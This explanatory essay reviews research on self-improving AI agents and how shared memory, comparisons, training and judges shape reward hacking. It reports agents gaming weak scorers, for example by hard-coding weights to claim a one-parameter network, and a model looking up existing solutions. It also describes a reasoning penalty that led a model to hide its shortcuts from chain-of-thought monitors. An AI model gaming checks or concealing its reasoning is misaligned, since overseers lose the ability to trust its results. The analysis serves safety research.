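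Agents can still do damage within the area they are allowed to edit. Rong He found that a narrower editing scope led Phi-4-mini to break more correct answers. The Infinity Machine's research agents exploited weak scoring four times without touching the scorer. In one task, which was to build the smallest network that could add ten-digit numbers, an agent claimed a network with one parameter after turning four of its weights into constants in the code. In two of the four cases, the agents had disclosed the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

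### Several proposals and a shared memory

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds on Hyperagents and generates three proposals for each parent, with different amounts of randomness. A fixed program checks that each proposal applies cleanly, compiles, and changes between 5 and 300 lines in one or both of the agent's main files. It then picks at random from the proposals that pass.

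This screen is loose, because a proposal that edits a main file can also add other files, which the program neither compiles nor counts. Bhutani and colleagues say the screen is "not a containment boundary". The size limits rule out one-line fixes and complete rewrites, and the researchers did not measure how many good changes this excludes.

A shared memory changes what the system proposes. After testing an edit, the system stores a short description of it and the change in score. Before the next edit, the proposer receives up to five successes and five of the worst failures from edits to other parents. Every ten generations, a separate model call, the auditor, reads the stored edits without any information about the task and identifies kinds of edits that the system has not tried.

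Bhutani and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on Polyglot. Every version in the table generated three proposals per parent.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 45% |
| Failures listed with the wrong results | 38% |
| No auditor | 30% |
| No shared memory or auditor | 28% |

A system with one proposal per parent and no memory also reached 28 percent, so generating and screening extra proposals added nothing by itself. In the second row, the prompt contained just as much text about failures but no longer identified which changes had done the most damage. On the paper-review task, the memory and the auditor together raised validation accuracy from 72 to 83 percent, again with the same number of proposals.

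Part of the auditor's apparent effect on Polyglot came from a change of language model. The auditor suggested that the agent choose between models, and the agent then switched from o3-mini to GPT-4o-mini for its tasks. When the agent used o3-mini throughout, the auditor raised the score only from 30 to 34 percent.

A shared memory can also spread the filter's mistakes. Suppose an agent starts asking for confirmation before it deletes files, and its score falls by two points because it finishes fewer tasks in time. Agents in other branches will then see this precaution in a list of changes to avoid. Bhutani and colleagues warn about this and recommend leaving such changes out of the list of failures or scoring them separately. Similarly, an exploit that raises the score would appear among the successes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies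 reward hacking as something that can pass between coding agents.

### Comparing attempts before making an edit

A single failed attempt, the starting point for edits in the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, may have many possible explanations. The Mendel Gödel Machine, built by Liu and colleagues, gives the proposer a comparison instead. It uses attempts already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra testing. Its three operators differ in what the proposer sees:

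| Operator | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One failed attempt by the parent |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Two attempts by the parent at different tasks, at least one of them failed |
| Cross-lineage hybridisation | Attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages, at least one of them failed |

The system picks a parent by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule, checks which operators the archive has evidence for, and draws one of these at random using preset weights. If one of two agents solved a task and the other failed it, the agent that failed reads both attempts, looks for what the other did differently, and adapts that behaviour to its own code. The system never copies code between agents. It also tests agents more often on tasks that others have failed, which makes more comparisons possible.

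Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. A scaffold has many parts, some of them faulty, and an agent solves a task only if every part that the task needs works. An editor that picks one of the suspect parts at random makes a successful repair with probability

p = s × (faulty suspects / all suspects)

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the editor has picked it. Suppose a failed task needs ten parts, one of which is faulty, and s is 0.6. Then p is 6 percent. If another task failed because of the same fault and shares only three parts with the first, there are three suspects and p rises to 20 percent. But if the two failures had different causes, all the shared parts might be sound, and the comparison would mislead the editor. The proof that comparisons help assumes that this doesn't happen.

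In the experiments, the Huxley and Mendel machines started from the same agent and used the same language model, and each was allowed 200 task attempts and 24 edits. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
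| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The lead is only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified and about nine on Polyglot. The resulting agent also did better on two benchmarks that were not used during its evolution.

However, Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, and one of their results suggests that the scores are noisy. Without cross-lineage hybridisation, the Mendel machine solved 74.6 percent of the Polyglot tasks, less than the Huxley machine did, even though this version still had one more operator than the Huxley machine. Without reaction-norm mutation, the Mendel machine solved 79.7 percent.

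Comparisons do not rule out any change. Their main drawback is that they direct edits towards weaknesses that show up as failed tasks, which leaves fewer edits for other improvements. They also need an archive with many entries, so early in a run the system behaves much like its predecessors.

### Training the proposer

Training changes the proposal distribution directly, and can make it better or worse. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. The model's rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

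Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without anyone choosing bad examples. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen-Turbo looked up an existing solution in 4.32 percent of its attempts at software tasks. These attempts passed 72.34 percent of the time, about 12 points above the average. If each round of training reproduced the mix of behaviours among the passing attempts, and each behaviour's pass rate stayed the same, lookups would rise to 5.2 percent of attempts after one round and about half after 16.

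The researchers therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's behaviour during training. Such a monitor initially acts as a filter, but if the model stops earning rewards for flagged attempts, the monitor also changes what the model proposes later.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an earlier intervention, made before the reinforcement-learning stage. Its developers took cases of reward hacking from their first experiments and turned them into training examples. In one typical case, an agent with a bug to fix installed a newer release of the same software and read the solution there. The developers also prepared the training environments, screened them for exploits and audited the training, so less hacking in the finished model would not by itself show that the examples had worked. Training of this kind may also discourage some useful behaviour, because a programmer with a real bug to fix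 often should look for a newer release.

In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour came from pretraining and from fine-tuning on example answers, not from reinforcement learning. This supports using good examples, at least for Gemini.

Later rewards can still overcome earlier training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after character training, which is meant to give a model stable values or rules of conduct. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. Some evaluation tasks had tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by hacking. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. A self-improving loop that keeps rewarding exploits could undo its proposer's initial good habits.

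### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

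*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run with the penalty on reasoning, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any production model.

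The penalty therefore changed how the model described its proposals but did not make the hacks less common. It also removed information a monitor could have used. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, OpenAI researchers found that reading a model's reasoning could reveal reward hacking far more effectively than checking only its actions and outputs. They also report that, under light training pressure, rewarding models for reasoning that satisfied the monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents.

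Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at another company. It warns that if developers use such a model's reasoning to start training its successors, those successors could inherit some of its tendency to conceal. In a self-improving system, one mistaken penalty could affect later proposers that never received it.

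### Different models to propose and to judge

Using a different model as the proposer changes the proposals. Replacing only the judge changes which proposals are accepted, and it affects the proposals themselves only if the judge's verdicts feed into later prompts or training.

A judge doesn't need to be as capable as the proposer. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o effectively monitored the stronger o3-mini. Both models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have done better.

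The evidence from MetaShare's auditor is also inconclusive. Bhutani and colleagues list the auditor as Claude Sonnet 4 in one place and as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the proposer, in another. The auditor improved the results, but the gain may have come from its instructions and the information it had access to.

When it runs without human help, The Infinity Machine splits its work among separate agents. One agent chooses a problem and writes the scoring program, another tries to fool that program, and a third checks the final answer without seeing the program. In one run, the agent choosing the problem recorded the best known result as 215, but the auditing agent found a public solution with 223. Ganesan notes that without the audit, the system would have reported a known result as a discovery.

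In another run, every check missed a scoring program that ranked designs backwards. The aim was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than the record 180 comparisons, but the program gave higher scores to larger designs. A design with 179 comparisons would have broken the record but scored 0.364, below the existing record's 0.455. The auditing agent had read the scoring rule as its author intended, so dividing the work did not prevent a shared error.

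Extra judges also reject some good changes. If two judges each reject 10 percent of them independently, requiring both to approve loses 19 percent.

### When the filter misses the problem

If an agent began saving users' passwords in a plain text file and no test checked for this, only some of the measures would still help.

| Measure | Changes the proposals? | Effect on a problem the tests miss |
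|---|---|---|
| Keeping files or tools out of reach | Yes | Prevents harm that requires them |
| Checking an edit's scope, size and compilation | No | None, unless the edit breaks one of these rules |
| Using poor forecasters less often | Yes | None, because the forecasts concern test results |
| Sharing past successes and failures | Yes | May spread the problem if it raises scores |
| Comparing attempts | Yes | Little, if the agents still pass |
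| Training on good examples | Yes | Helps if the lesson extends to this case |
| Penalising written reasoning | Mainly the explanations | May hide the problem |
| Adding a different judge | Not by itself | Helps if the judge notices what the tests missed |

A measure that relies on test results misses whatever the tests miss. The Mendel Gödel Machine may be very good at finding why an agent failed, but if an agent stores passwords badly and passes every test, the machine has no failure to explain. If storing passwords that way makes the agent slightly faster, MetaShare could recommend the change to other branches.

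Limits on access work without a test for the harm. An agent without a network connection can't send the passwords anywhere, even if nobody checks for them. But it can still write them to a file in its own folder, and it can't look up documentation online. A quantilizer also works without a test for the harm, but it can't make the harm rarer than it is in the base distribution.

Training can make it rarer, even if the filter ignores passwords. But developers are unlikely to write training examples about a problem they haven't thought of, so the model would have to generalise from other cases. Models trained on minor reward hacks did generalise to serious ones, so bad behaviour can extend well beyond the training examples. To protect against an unforeseen problem, good behaviour would have to generalise as far and persist through later training with rewards.
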